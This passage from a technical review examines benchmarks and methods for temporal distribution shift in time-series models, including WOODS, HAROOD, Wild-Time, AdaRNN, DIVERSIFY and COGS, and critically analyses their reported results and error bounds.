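A predictor that repeats the previous label had an actual accuracy of 85.3%, because the labels come in long runs. Its 14.7% error rate means that the label changes about once every seven records, or every three and a half hours.

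Runs of identical labels make a useless drift detector look good. Žliobaitė simulated a detector that raises alarms at random. After each alarm, the classifier discards its older labels and restarts from the latest ones. It predicts the most common label among those it has kept. With no alarms, it always predicts "down" and scores 58%. With an alarm at every step, it repeats the last label and scores 85%. Between these extremes, accuracy rises with the number of false alarms. On labels without runs, the alarms would not have helped.

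Only two of the ten adaptive classifiers that Žliobaitė ran beat the simple rule, scoring 88.6% and 86.7%. Žliobaitė also collected published results for 17 methods, and 11 scored below 85.3%. The electricity market probably does drift, since habits and seasons change. But following the latest label works so well that this strictly chronological test makes adaptation look better than it is, and a high score is weak evidence that a method handles drift.

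The dataset is still in use. *AIBL* (2026), which introduces a classifier with a structured memory, includes an experiment on the last 35,312 records, with the true label revealed after every prediction. The paper sensibly makes no claims about how quickly a method recovers from a drift, since nobody has marked when the market drifted. Accuracy on those records still needs to be compared with the accuracy of always predicting the previous label over the same period.

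## What do benchmarks split by time show?

A model can score well on held-out data from its training period and still fail on later data (*Drift Happens*, 2026). Benchmarks split by time measure this failure. In these benchmarks, accuracy often falls on later data, and methods designed for distribution shift rarely do much better than ordinary training. The benchmarks reveal less about how one person's signal changes, because many compare periods that contain different people.

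### Source-domains and time-domains

WOODS, released by Gagnon-Audet and colleagues in 2022, was an early attempt to bring OOD testing to time series. No large pretrained models for such data existed at the time. Gagnon-Audet and colleagues distinguish source-domains, where a whole recording belongs to one domain, from time-domains, where a single recording can pass through several. In their smartwatch example, the wearers are source-domains and the times of day are time-domains. Researchers still use the distinction, for instance in *Assessing the Robustness of Climate Foundation Models under No-Analog Distribution Shifts* (2026).

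Only three of the ten WOODS datasets have time-domains, and one of those is synthetic. Five of the seven real datasets have source-domains, such as different EEG machines, age groups or smart devices. Gagnon-Audet and colleagues acknowledge this bias towards source-domains.

The first real dataset with time-domains contains 13 years of half-hourly electricity demand from five Australian states. The task is to forecast the next day from the previous week. The 13 domains are the 12 calendar months and public holidays. This division relies on prior knowledge about seasons and holidays. It isn't chronological, because the January domain contains every January in the data. If demand changed slowly over the 13 years, each domain would mix data from early and late in that change, much as a group of people contains everyone's early and late windows.

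The other real dataset consists of acted conversations in which a model has to name the emotion in each utterance. The domains depend on whether the speaker's emotion has changed since their previous utterance and, if so, between which emotions. The domain label therefore reveals part of the answer. In the "sad–frustrated" domain, for example, every utterance is either sad or frustrated. The mix of classes differs between domains by construction, so a gap between them isn't necessarily temporal shift in the strict sense.

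For electricity demand and emotions, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues trained on all the domains and held none out. Their "in-distribution" figure is the average over domains, and their "out-of-distribution" figure is the result on the worst one. With ordinary training, the root-mean-square error on electricity demand (lower is better) was 232 in distribution and 397 out of distribution. Accuracy on emotions was 69.1% in distribution and 57.7% out of distribution. These gaps may not be losses from change over time, because the worst of 13 domains will nearly always look worse than the average, and the researchers concede that one domain may simply be harder than the rest.

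GroupDRO is designed to reduce error on the worst domain, but its worst-domain error on electricity was 409, slightly higher than the 397 of ordinary training. The best method, IB-ERM, which discourages features from varying within a domain, reached 394, an improvement well within the variation between repeated runs. Ordinary training also used the domain labels, to give small domains extra weight, but this had little effect. Without that weighting, the worst-domain error was 410.

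### A synthetic test with correct time labels

The synthetic time-domain dataset is more informative because its designers knew exactly what changes and when. Each example is a video of four coloured digits. From the second frame on, the model must predict whether the sum of the current and previous digits is odd or even. The designers added noise to the labels, so the correct answer matches the label only 75% of the time. The digit's colour agrees with the label 90% of the time in the second frame, 80% in the third and 10% in the fourth. Models train on the second and third frames and are tested on the fourth.

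On the training frames, a rule based on colour is right 85% of the time, and a rule based on the digits is right 75% of the time. On the fourth frame, the colour rule is right only 10% of the time. When the researchers chose settings using data from the training frames, all nine methods scored about 10% on the fourth frame, so every chosen model had evidently learned the colour rule. Even if some settings had produced a model that relied on the digits, it would have scored 10 points lower than a colour model on the validation data, so the researchers would not have chosen it.

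When the researchers chose settings on the test frame instead, ordinary training reached 28.6%. Two methods, IRM and VREx, reached about 51%, which is chance level for a question with two answers. IRM looks for features for which the same final classifier is best in every domain, and VREx penalizes differences in error between domains. Random guessing has the same error in every domain, so it incurs no VREx penalty. The two methods had apparently stopped using colour without learning to use the digits. The network was capable of the task, since it scored 98.8% on a version without colour or label noise.

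The in-distribution score for this dataset shows a further problem specific to time. A network trained on all three labelled frames reached 91%, 81% and 90% accuracy on them, although no rule based on the digits could exceed 75%. The network reads the frames in order, so it probably learned to use colour one way in the first two labelled frames and the opposite way in the last. In a version where the colour rule differed between videos rather than between frames, a frame's position did not indicate which rule applied, and accuracy was between 68% and 75%. A method that finds a rule that holds at all times therefore could not close the whole published gap of 79 points on the time version. A model that can identify the current period can learn a separate shortcut for each period it has seen, and those shortcuts don't help in a new period.

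### Sixteen methods on wearable sensors

HAROOD comes closer to testing how one person's signal changes over time, because its cross-time test splits recordings of the same people into four periods. Lu and colleagues compared 16 methods on six datasets, three of which have a cross-time version. They ran every method with a convolutional network and with a Transformer, which can relate any part of a window to any other.

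Because each period was held out in turn, only one run in four trains entirely on earlier data and tests on later data. In two of the others, the training data comes from both before and after the test period, so the model only has to interpolate.

No method was best on every task. CORAL was best at recognising the activities of new people in one dataset, URM was best in another, and ordinary training was best on new sensor positions. Overall rankings also depended heavily on the network. ERM++, a more carefully engineered version of ordinary training, led on the cross-time tests and overall with the convolutional network, but fell to 14th overall with the Transformer. ANDMask rose from 14th with the convolutional network to the top three with the Transformer. The overall rankings add up each method's rank on every task, so they can make small differences in accuracy look large. On one dataset,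 nearly all the methods had similar, high accuracy.

Choosing settings on the test domain added nearly 2 points but left the order of the methods largely unchanged. With the convolutional network, ordinary training moved from 11th to 8th. The choice of settings may matter more for individual methods, since Lu and colleagues tried only 20 combinations for each.

They also repeated the EMG cross-time test with three window lengths. The table gives the accuracy of selected methods in per cent, with each one's rank among the 16 in brackets.

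| Method | 0.1 seconds | 0.2 seconds | 0.5 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fish | 77.7 (1) | 79.0 (1) | 78.5 (2) |
| Fishr | 77.4 (2) | 76.3 (2) | 79.1 (1) |
| CORAL | 77.0 (3) | 74.7 (3) | 76.0 (5) |
| GroupDRO | 76.8 (4) | 74.4 (4) | 74.9 (9) |
| RSC | 76.6 (6) | 72.9 (8) | 77.7 (3) |
| ERM | 75.4 (9) | 72.8 (9) | 75.6 (6) |
| ERM++ | 64.7 (12) | 69.4 (11) | 73.3 (11) |
| VREx | 62.7 (14) | 65.2 (13) | 76.1 (4) |

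VREx rose from 14th to 4th as the windows got longer, while GroupDRO fell from 4th to 9th. In a test of only one window length, either method could have ranked higher. Many of the differences between methods are also small, and the table has no error bars. With 0.1-second windows, less than 2 points separate the third-ranked method from the ninth.

Fish and Fishr took the top two places at every length, and Fish beat ordinary training by 2.4, 6.2 and 2.9 points. Both methods compare gradients, the directions in which training would adjust the network. Fish favours adjustments that suit all domains at once, and Fishr makes the spread of the gradients similar across domains. These results are the best evidence in HAROOD that an OOD method can help with change over time, though they come from a single dataset.

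ERM++ did worse than ordinary training at every length, which is hard to reconcile with its lead on cross-time tests. The table doesn't show which network ERM++ used. If it was the convolutional one, the lead must come from the other two datasets.

Results also depend on the network used. In another HAROOD comparison on EMG data, Fish beat ordinary training by 11.3 points with a small network but only 4.3 points with a large one. Recurrent networks, which process a signal step by step, barely learned the task. They scored between 17% and 30% with every method, while guessing among the six gestures would score about 17%.

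### Training on the past and testing on the future

*Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) used a stricter design in which all the test data come after the training data. Its six tasks use images, text and hospital records. In one task, models learned from yearbook portraits taken before 1970 and then predicted the gender of students in later ones.

The table shows how well ordinary training performs on held-out data from the training years and on later years, then how well three OOD methods perform on the later years. The figures are accuracy in per cent, except for hospital deaths, where they are the percentage chance that the model ranks a patient who died as higher risk than one who survived.

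| Task | ERM, training years | ERM, later years | CORAL, later | GroupDRO, later | IRM, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender from yearbook photos | 98.0 | 79.5 | 77.5 | 77.1 | 80.5 |
| Land use from satellite images | 58.1 | 54.1 | 49.4 | 43.9 | 45.0 |
| Hospital readmission | 73.0 | 61.3 | 57.3 | 56.1 | 56.5 |
| Death in hospital | 90.9 | 72.9 | 78.0 | 76.9 | 76.2 |
| Topic of news headlines | 79.4 | 70.4 | 70.1 | 69.5 | 70.2 |
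| Subject of preprint titles | 53.8 | 45.9 | 42.3 | 39.1 | 35.8 |

Models trained in the ordinary way lost between 4 and 18.5 points. These losses don't show how common harmful shift is, because Yao and colleagues chose datasets where performance dropped substantially. *Tracking Adaptation Time* (2026) warns that, in general, a gap between periods may partly reflect how hard each period is. Yao and colleagues trained models on both early and late data and concluded that shift, rather than difficulty, explained the drops.

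The drop in performance doesn't always grow with time. On the yearbook photos, models did better on portraits from 1991–1996 than on those from 1981–1986, although the later portraits were further from the training years.

The three OOD methods did worse than ordinary training in 14 of the 18 comparisons. The exception was predicting hospital deaths, where all three did better by 3 to 5 points. But ordinary training's score on that task had a standard deviation of 9 points across three runs, so the advantage could easily be due to chance.

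The comparison wasn't entirely even, because Yao and colleagues trained the OOD methods one period after another, while ordinary training used all the data at once. On satellite images, plain fine-tuning in chronological order scored only 44.3%, close to GroupDRO and IRM. The training order may explain much of why the OOD methods did worse than ordinary training on that task. It doesn't explain the result on preprint titles, where chronological fine-tuning beat ordinary training by more than 4 points.

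### Different people in each period

A drop in accuracy between calendar periods doesn't have to involve change in any one source. For a class y, the distribution of the pooled data at time t is

P_t(x | y) = Σ_s P_t(s | y) P_t(x | y, s).

The sum is over sources s, such as people, newspapers or hospitals. Even if P_t(x | y, s) stays the same for every source, the pooled distribution changes when some sources leave and others arrive.

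The yearbook photos in Wild-Time show different students in each period, so the benchmark measures how each generation of students differed from earlier ones, not how the same people changed as they aged. News headlines and preprint titles likewise come from changing groups of writers, and satellite images come from many places. Hospital records may include several admissions of the same patient, but the benchmark pools them with everyone else's. Wild-Time is good evidence that models trained on past data can fail on future data, but weak evidence about temporal shift in the strict sense.

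HAROOD's cross-time test avoids much of this problem because the same people should appear in every period.

### Can a model be extrapolated into the future?

If data change in a regular way, a model trained on successive periods might too, and researchers could extrapolate the trend. Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025), in *Temporal Generalization*, tested this on two news-writing tasks and four Wild-Time datasets. They trained a model on each period in turn, starting from the previous period's model, and saved each one. They then used the saved models to try to build a better one for future periods.

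One approach was to average the parameters of past networks. Another was to shrink all the parameters of the latest one, on the theory that training had made it overconfident about the present. A third was to extrapolate. If θ_t is the latest set of parameters and θ_{t−1} the one before, the extrapolated set is

θ_t + α(θ_t − θ_{t−1}),

where α sets the size of the step. The researchers chose α using only data that would have been available at the time, so the future couldn't leak into the choice.

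None of these approaches consistently beat the latest network unchanged. Shrinking the parameters helped on the news-writing tasks but not on the Wild-Time data. Extrapolation did worse than the latest network. To see why, Madaan and colleagues used future data to choose α on one of the tasks. The best value was often below 1 and sometimes negative, so the best step was sometimes backwards. They also tested GroupDRO, IRM and a version of CORAL on the Wild-Time data, and again no method was consistently best.

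Madaan and colleagues concluded that progress depends less on new algorithms than on justified assumptions about how the data change. Without such assumptions, the future could differ from the past in any way. Some causes of shift in body signals might support such assumptions. For example, a model could predict the direction of change as a muscle tires during a long contraction, but not where the electrodes will sit after the wearer next puts them on.

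A newer method has had more success with extrapolation. Cai, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Temporal Domain Generalization*, kept a large pretrained network fixed and learned a small correction to it,

ΔW(t) = B F_t A.

The matrices B and A are the same for all periods, and only the small matrix F_t changes with time. In the main version, F_t = exp(tW), where W is learned, so the correction follows a smooth path that the method can extend to future periods. This is far easier than predicting millions of parameters separately.

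The method came first in nine of ten comparisons on real data. The exception was a Wild-Time-based comparison on preprint titles, where simple fine-tuning in chronological order did slightly better. On yearbook photos, the method cut the error of one pretrained network from 13.8% with ordinary training to 9.3%, and that of a larger one from 12.5% to 6.1%. The gains on headlines were smaller, between 0.3 and 2.8 points.

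These results weaken the case that nothing beats the latest model, but they fit the argument that assumptions matter. The method assumes that the best correction changes smoothly, and it did best on an artificial task where this was exactly true. Cai and colleagues rotated two clouds of points by 18 degrees per period, trained on 15 periods and tested on the next five. The method's error was between 0.6% and 2.4%, compared with 18.5% to 23.5% for ordinary training. The form of the assumption mattered on yearbook photos too, where replacing the smooth path with a recurrent network raised the error from 9.3% to 12.9%. None of their datasets contains body signals, and a method that relies on smooth change would probably do poorly after an electrode cap is refitted.

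### Are the domain labels or the methods to blame?

OOD methods may have trouble beating ordinary training because their domain labels carry too little information, or because the methods don't work well even with good labels. The first explanation seems plausible for data split by time. In Wild-Time, the domains are sliding windows that can overlap. Neighbouring three-year windows share two years, so a method that compares them has little difference to learn from. Yao and colleagues also note that the distribution need not change between one time step and the next. The boundaries between months in WOODS and between quarters in HAROOD were likewise chosen without knowing where the data change.

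But poor labels can't fully explain these results, because the methods also struggle when the labels are good. In the synthetic video task, the labels mark every change exactly, and no method beat chance by a meaningful margin. On the five real WOODS datasets with source-domains, the labels mark known differences such as the recording machine, and ordinary training lost between 5 and 33 points on a new domain. Only one of the eight OOD methods had a better average than ordinary training, by 1.2 points. IRM and VREx did worse than ordinary training on average, though they were the best methods on the synthetic tasks when the researchers selected models on the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found much the same on images, where the domains are fixed and often easy to see.

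In the HAROOD results for EMG, by contrast, Fish and Fishr beat ordinary training with only crude quarters as labels, so some methods can help. It's less clear that the labels are the reason. RSC, which forces a network to predict without the features it relies on most and needs no domain labels, also beat ordinary training at all three window lengths, though by only 0.1 points at 0.2 seconds. In the DIVERSIFY experiments, CORAL improved accuracy on held-out people even when its domain labels were random.

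Some of the weak results come from the choice of settings rather than from the labels or the methods. On the synthetic videos, validation on the training frames would favour a model that relied on colour over one that relied on the digits. In HAROOD, the MLDG method scored about 25% on EMG gestures at every window length. Lu and colleagues suspect that their limited search missed its best settings, so the score is weak evidence of how well MLDG could work.

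These results are stronger evidence against the methods, and against the usual way of choosing their settings, than against the domain labels. Better labels might still help with gradual or hidden change in one person's signal, because none of these benchmarks varies only the labels. A fair test would train one method several times on the same recordings, each time defining the domains differently (by person, by period, at random or with an algorithm), and then test every version on the same later data. HAROOD can't provide the comparison with domains found by an algorithm, because none of its 16 methods is designed to find hidden domains.

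## Can an algorithm find the hidden domains by itself?

Several algorithms divide training data into domains without domain labels, and most beat ordinary training on published tests, sometimes by a lot. It is less clear whether the domains they find correspond to real changes in a signal, or whether finding them produces the gains.

### Cutting a series where it changes most

Du, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *AdaRNN*, assumed that a series consists of K consecutive periods. The distribution P(x) differs between periods but not within them, and P(y | x) stays the same throughout. They call this temporal covariate shift. Nobody knows in advance how many periods there are or where they begin, so their algorithm, AdaRNN, looks for the periods that differ most. It maximizes

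(1/K) Σ_{i≠j} d(D_i, D_j),

where D_i is the data in period i and d is a distance such as MMD. Trying every set of boundaries would take too long. The algorithm therefore cuts the series into ten equal parts and considers only the nine boundaries between them. It picks the boundary with the largest distance between the data before it and the data after it, then adds more boundaries in the same way until there are K periods.

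The formula that Du and colleagues describe as an average distance actually gives K − 1 times the average, because it divides a sum of K(K − 1) terms by K. It therefore favours many periods even when they are no further apart. They tried 2, 3, 5, 7 and 10 periods. Air quality forecasts were best with three periods at one measuring station and five at another, and got worse with more.

The argument for seeking the most different periods is that a model that copes with them in training has a better chance of coping with an unknown period later. AdaRNN then trains a recurrent network to make predictions while penalizing differences in its internal states across periods. Each time step has its own weight in this penalty, which grows whenever the states at that step have become less similar since the previous round of training.

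Du and colleagues tested whether the choice of periods matters by splitting the air-quality data from one Beijing station into two periods in three different ways, then applying the same matching each time.

| Where the cut came from | MMD between the periods | Forecast error |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.898 | 0.0233 |
| Chosen to make the periods similar | 0.910 | 0.0239 |
| AdaRNN | 0.932 | 0.0164 |

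AdaRNN's cut gave an error 30% lower than the random one. That is a large effect for such a small difference in distance, and the "similar" periods were further apart than the random ones on this measure. With only three cuts, something other than distance could explain the lower error.

The results match those for the Tiantan station, where a plain recurrent network had an error of 0.0475. A random cut followed by matching therefore removed about half the error, and AdaRNN's better cut removed a further seventh, so most of the improvement did not depend on placing the boundary correctly.

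On data from 30 people who carried smartphones during six activities, AdaRNN reached 88.4% accuracy, compared with 85.7% for a plain recurrent network. A simpler method that used the same periods but matched only the network's final output reached 86.4%. The way of matching therefore contributed more than the periods did. Du and colleagues attribute the shift in these data to different users and activities, so the boundaries between periods may have fallen between people or activities as much as within one person's recording.

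### How DIVERSIFY assigns windows to domains

AdaRNN can find only unbroken periods. If a muscle tires, recovers and tires again, AdaRNN either puts the two tired stretches in different periods or groups them with the recovery between them. DIVERSIFY labels each window separately, so windows from different times can belong to the same domain. It doesn't use the time of a window, which suits states that recur but also means that the domains it finds may reflect differences other than changes over time.

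The user chooses K, the number of hidden distributions in the mixture. Training then repeats three steps.

The first step trains the main network, which extracts features from the windows, to predict a combined label

s = d′ × C + y.

Here d′ is the window's current domain (0 to K − 1), C is the number of classes, and y is the window's class (1 to C). With six gestures and three domains, there are 18 combined labels, and a window of gesture 4 in domain 2 gets the label 2 × 6 + 4 = 16. At the start, every window has d′ = 0, so the network learns only the gestures.

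The second step sorts the windows into domains. A small layer turns the features of window i into a shorter list of numbers, zᵢ, which feeds two classifiers. One predicts the domain and the other predicts the gesture. Between zᵢ and the gesture classifier sits a gradient reversal layer, which passes numbers forward unchanged but flips the sign of the corrections that come back during training. The gesture classifier learns to recognise the gesture, while the layer below it learns to make that as hard as possible. If this works, zᵢ contains little information about the gesture. The algorithm then computes a centre for each domain,

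μ_k = Σᵢ δ_k(xᵢ) zᵢ / Σᵢ δ_k(xᵢ),

where δ_k(xᵢ) is the predicted probability that window i belongs to domain k. Each window joins the domain with the nearest centre. The algorithm recomputes each centre as the plain average of its windows and assigns the windows once more. This is much like the standard clustering method k-means.

The third step swaps the roles of the gesture and domain classifiers. A gesture classifier trains normally, and a domain classifier sits behind the gradient reversal layer, so the features keep information about the gesture but lose it about the domain. This is the DANN method, using domains the algorithm found instead of ones it was given. The second and third steps adjust only the last few layers, and the finished classifier combines the main network with the layers from the third step.

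Removing the gesture before sorting the windows keeps the domains from matching the gestures. If the two domains were "fists" and "relaxed hands", the third step would erase the difference between a fist and a relaxed hand, which the classifier needs.

### The "worst case" and the error bound

A set of windows can be divided into K groups in many ways. A random division produces groups that are nearly alike, which leaves almost nothing for the third step to remove. Lu and colleagues want the division in which the groups differ most, which they call the "worst-case" scenario, because it preserves the most diversity. However, no term in their training objective measures the distance between groups. The groups move apart because the network learns to predict its own domain labels, which is easier when the domains are distinct.

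They support the idea with a bound on the error in an unseen domain. It uses the H-divergence, which for two distributions P and Q and a family H of yes-or-no rules is

d_H(P, Q) = 2 sup_{h∈H} |Pr_P(h = 1) − Pr_Q(h = 1)|.

The divergence d_H is twice the difference in the rate of "yes" answers between the two distributions, for the rule that makes this difference largest, so it lies between 0 and 2. Suppose muscle strength is spread evenly between 1 and 3 early on and between 2 and 4 later, and the rules are cutoffs. The rule "above 2" is true of half the early windows and all the late ones, and no other cutoff does better, so the divergence is 2 × 0.5 = 1. If a family contains the opposite of each of its rules, the best rule's accuracy at telling equal numbers of early and late windows apart is 1/2 + d_H/4, which is 75% in this example.

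The bound uses a variant, d, in which each rule marks the examples on which two classifiers disagree. Let P₁, …, P_K be the training domains with weights φᵢ, and let Q be the test domain. For any classifier h,

error_Q(h) ≤ λ′ + Σᵢ φᵢ error_{Pᵢ}(h) + ½ min_{S∈O} d(S, Q) + ½ max_{i,j} d(Pᵢ, Pⱼ).

The term λ′ is the error that even an ideal classifier would make across the distributions involved, and Lu and colleagues treat it as small. The second term is the average training error. The third is half the distance from the test domain to the nearest member of O, the set of all distributions that are no further from the training mixture than the largest distance between two training domains. The last term is half that largest distance.

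Lu and colleagues think the bound justifies both halves of the algorithm. Pushing the groups apart enlarges O, which can bring it closer to the test domain and reduce the third term. Making the features alike across groups then reduces the last term.

The trouble is that the same gap appears in both terms. Call it r, and let D be the distance from the training mixture to the test domain. The divergence obeys the triangle inequality, so the nearest member of O is at least D − r away from the test domain. The last two terms therefore add up to at least

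½(D − r) + ½r = ½D.

The standard bound, which ignores hidden domains, has exactly ½D here, or 0.5 if D = 1. With the same D, a gap of 0.4 gives at least 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5, and a gap of 0.8 gives at least 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5. A gap of 1.4 gives at least 0.7, which is worse than the standard bound. Apart from the λ terms, dividing the data into domains cannot tighten the guarantee for a fixed set of features, and too large a gap loosens it.

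The algorithm can still work, because its third step changes the features and may reduce D itself. That will happen if the differences between the groups it finds resemble the differences between the training data and the test data. For example, if one person's windows vary in strength and new people also differ in strength, features that don't depend on strength will help with both kinds of variation. We can't tell from the bound when such a resemblance exists, so the case for DIVERSIFY depends on experiments.

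### Results on new people, positions and datasets

The table gives average accuracy in per cent for five kinds of test. Mixup, one of the competing methods, trains on weighted blends of pairs of examples.

| Test | ERM | Best rival | DIVERSIFY |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, forearm EMG | 67.4 | 75.8 (AdaRNN) | 77.1 |
| New people, three activity datasets | 75.7 | 78.6 (Mixup) | 81.0 |
| New sensor position | 30.6 | 36.0 (Mixup) | 37.4 |
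| New dataset | 33.3 | 41.2 (DANN) | 51.1 |
| One person to another | 50.2 | 55.9 (RSC) | 61.7 |

DIVERSIFY came first in all five, beating ordinary training by 5 to 18 points. Its lead over the best rival was small in two of them. On EMG, AdaRNN was slightly better on one of the four groups of people, though Lu and colleagues note that it used a stronger network. AdaRNN did much worse on the activity datasets, where it averaged 73.2%, less than ordinary training.

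The gain on EMG depends on the network. DIVERSIFY beat ordinary training by 10 to 12 points with convolutional networks of three sizes, but by 2.8 points with a Transformer, from 77.4% to 80.2%. Ordinary training with a Transformer did as well as DIVERSIFY with the main convolutional network, so changing the network and ignoring domains could have given most of the improvement in gesture decoding.

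### Training on one person

The last row of the table is the most relevant to change within a person. Lu and colleagues trained on one person and tested on another, using four pairs of people from each of three activity datasets. Every domain DIVERSIFY found therefore lay within a single person, so its performance can't be explained by its telling people apart, as it might be when the training data contain several people.

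| Dataset | ERM | Mixup | RSC | DIVERSIFY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSADS | 51.3 | 62.7 | 59.1 | 67.6 |
| USC-HAD | 46.2 | 46.3 | 49.0 | 55.0 |
| PAMAP2 | 53.1 | 58.6 | 59.7 | 62.5 |

DIVERSIFY had the highest score on each dataset and beat ordinary training by 11.5 points on average. Mixup and RSC, which don't look for domains, beat it by 5.6 and 5.7 points. So general methods that discourage a network from relying too heavily on a few features achieved about half of DIVERSIFY's gain. The other half is reasonable evidence that one person's data contain variation worth finding.

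The variation between these groups could come from where in the stride each window starts, as with the walking groups discussed earlier, rather than from change over time. A classifier that ignores where the window starts will do better on everyone, including a new person, so the score would rise in the same way even if the training person's gait had never changed.

The test also uses data from a different person rather than from the same person at a later time. Learning to ignore changes in one person's data over time may help with differences between people, for example if both involve signal strength. Showing that DIVERSIFY copes with temporal shift would require training it on a person's early data and testing it on that person's later data.

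### Do the found groups explain the gains?

Lu and colleagues removed parts of DIVERSIFY one at a time. Accuracy fell when they sorted windows by features that still contained information about the class, which fits the example of fists and relaxed hands. It fell badly when they trained the main network on domain labels alone, because the features then contained too little information about the activity. It also fell when they trained the network on class labels alone, and they argue that the features then contain too little information to find the domains. Increasing K did not always improve accuracy.

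These experiments show that the parts of the algorithm work together, but not that the groups reflect real distributions. None of them replaces DIVERSIFY's groups with random ones while keeping the rest of the algorithm. That comparison matters because random labels can help by themselves, as they did for CORAL and in AdaRNN's air-quality test.

The closest thing to the missing comparison is the experiment with random domain labels in the extended paper. Lu and colleagues left one wrist movement out of the forearm training data. On the five gestures kept in training, DIVERSIFY reached 86.3%, compared with 75.6% for DANN with random labels. DIVERSIFY's third step is essentially DANN, so the gap of nearly 11 points suggests that the groups it found are more useful than random ones. But DIVERSIFY also trains its main network on the combined labels, which may improve its results regardless of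 what the groups represent.

The random labels also make these results a poor guide to how DIVERSIFY compares with methods that have sensible domains. DIVERSIFY beat the best competing method by almost 10 points on familiar gestures. In the earlier EMG test, where competing methods could use the groups of people as domains, it beat the best one with the same network by 4.3 points. The two tests also used different gestures, so the random labels may not explain the whole difference.

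DIVERSIFY had a further advantage because Lu and colleagues chose K by oracle selection. If all nine values they tried were equally good and the scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of the nine would score about 1.5 points too high on average. That would be enough to erase the lead over AdaRNN on EMG, but it is far less than the lead over ordinary training. Lu and colleagues also report that DIVERSIFY did well over a wide range of settings, which suggests that K was not decisive.

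The algorithm looks for distinct groups, so the large H-divergence between the groups it finds, which they offer as another sign that these groups are good, adds little evidence. If we split any set of windows at the median strength, even windows from a stationary signal, the rule "stronger than the median" separates the halves perfectly, and the H-divergence is 2, the highest possible value. By the argument above, a large divergence doesn't guarantee better accuracy on new data either.

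All the test domains in these experiments were people, sensor positions or datasets. The gains are evidence that DIVERSIFY helps with those shifts, and that it can do so without domain labels from prior knowledge. Any benefit for temporal shift has to be inferred from these results, but HAROOD's cross-time data could test it directly.

### Finding domains in what does not predict the class

*COGS* (Song, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) finds the groups in a different way. It assumes that a recording x_t is a transformation of a few hidden variables z_t, each of which depends on the recent past, on random noise and on a factor θ_d that is constant within a domain but differs between domains. Some of the hidden variables have a stable relation to the class, while the others are related to it only by accident, in a way that varies between domains. In the paper's example, a hospital's identity may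 be associated with respiratory failure because hospitals differ in quality, whereas low blood oxygen has the same effect everywhere.

COGS alternates between two stages. In the first, it estimates the hidden variables and learns, for each one, the probability that it belongs to the stable kind. Only variables of that kind feed the classifier, and a penalty discourages the classifier from having different errors in different domains, as in VREx. In the second stage, COGS takes the remaining variables, clusters the windows by them and keeps a "prototype", or typical example, for each cluster. The prototypes move gradually,

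v_k(new) = m · v_k(old) + (1 − m) · c_k,

where c_k is the centre of the current cluster k and m, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the prototype changes. Each window then gets the domain label of the most similar prototype. Like DIVERSIFY, COGS sorts by features that are supposed to say nothing about the class, but it gets them by selecting variables rather than by stripping information out of all of them.

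Song and colleagues describe the stable variables as causes of the class, which fits the hospital example better than it fits wearable sensors, where the activity causes the readings. This mismatch doesn't affect how the algorithm runs, but it weakens the causal theory as a reason to expect good results on sensor data. Under the theorem they rely on, one can recover the hidden variables if the data come from enough sufficiently different domains and those domains are known. COGS has to infer the domains from those same hidden variables, which is circular. The next section discusses the conditions that determine whether such a procedure can find the right answer.

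The table shows average accuracy (%) when Song and colleagues held out each of four fixed domains in turn. They reran the older methods themselves.

| Dataset | ERM | AdaRNN | DIVERSIFY | COGS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USC-HAD | 65.9 | 70.6 | 69.0 | 71.2 |
| PAMAP2 | 48.6 | 56.5 | 50.9 | 60.7 |
| WESAD | 47.4 | 48.6 | 51.3 | 59.0 |
| DSADS | 78.1 | 80.6 | 81.1 | 83.9 |

COGS came first on all four datasets, beating ordinary training by 5 to 12 points. The rerun of DIVERSIFY is just as useful, because the researchers who ran it had no stake in that method. DIVERSIFY again beat ordinary training on every dataset, but only by 2 to 4 points. On the three activity datasets that both teams used to test on held-out groups, its average gain was 2.8 points in the rerun and 5.3 points in the original paper.

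The order of the older methods also changed. In the original DIVERSIFY experiments, AdaRNN trailed DIVERSIFY by 5 points on USC-HAD and 10 points on PAMAP2, but in the rerun it was ahead on both. The two teams' set-ups must have differed considerably, since ordinary training scored 77% on PAMAP2 in one paper and 49% in the other. A lead of a few points in a single paper is therefore weak evidence, and this applies to COGS too until another team has rerun it.

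EIIL, another of the rivals, also infers domains. It sorts the training examples into groups so that the relation between features and class differs as much as possible from group to group, then trains for invariance across them. It beat ordinary training by 3.9 points on WESAD, but on the other three datasets the difference was less than 1 point in either direction. Inferring domains does not always help, so it matters how they are inferred.

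Song and colleagues also compared versions of COGS that use predefined domains with versions that infer them, which few other papers do. The first two rows below use the predefined domains.

| Version | PAMAP2 | USC-HAD | WESAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| All hidden variables | 53.8 | 66.7 | 50.4 |
| Stable variables only | 55.9 | 67.4 | 52.0 |
| Stable variables, inferred domains | 60.1 | 71.2 | 58.1 |

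Switching to inferred domains added between 4 and 6 points, more than restricting the classifier to stable variables did. This is the most direct evidence so far that inferred domains can be better for training than predefined ones. But the switch also introduced new training objectives, including one that keeps the stable features uncorrelated with the domain features, and these might have helped even with the predefined domains. There is again no version with random domains. The full model's scores on PAMAP2 and WESAD are up to one point lower here than in the main results, which gives some idea of how much such figures can vary.

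### Normalization as a simpler rival

If the main thing that changes over time is the level or spread of a signal, there may be no need to find domains. One can standardize each stretch of data separately. A forecasting method called RevIN (reversible instance normalization) does this and then undoes it. If μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the recent past, the network receives

(x − μ)/σ

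and produces a forecast on the same scale, which RevIN multiplies by σ before adding μ back.

In *Tackling Time-Series Forecasting Generalization via Mitigating Concept Drift*, Zhao, Liu and Prakash (2025) compared this with domain-based methods on weekly counts of flu-like illness, daily exchange rates and two sets of hourly temperatures from electrical transformers. They use "temporal shift" to mean a change in the distribution of the series itself, not a change within one class and subject. Time series rarely come with domain labels, so the researchers cut the training data into equal segments and used those as domains for GroupDRO, IRM and VREx. EIIL inferred its own domains. All the methods in the table used the same forecasting network. The table shows mean squared errors averaged over four forecasting distances (lower is better).

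| Method | Flu-like illness | Exchange rates | Transformer 1 | Transformer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 3.705 | 0.819 | 0.254 | 0.937 |
| GroupDRO, equal segments | 2.285 | 0.821 | 0.278 | 1.150 |
| IRM, equal segments | 2.248 | 0.846 | 0.201 | 0.878 |
| EIIL, inferred domains | 2.036 | 0.822 | 0.212 | 1.122 |
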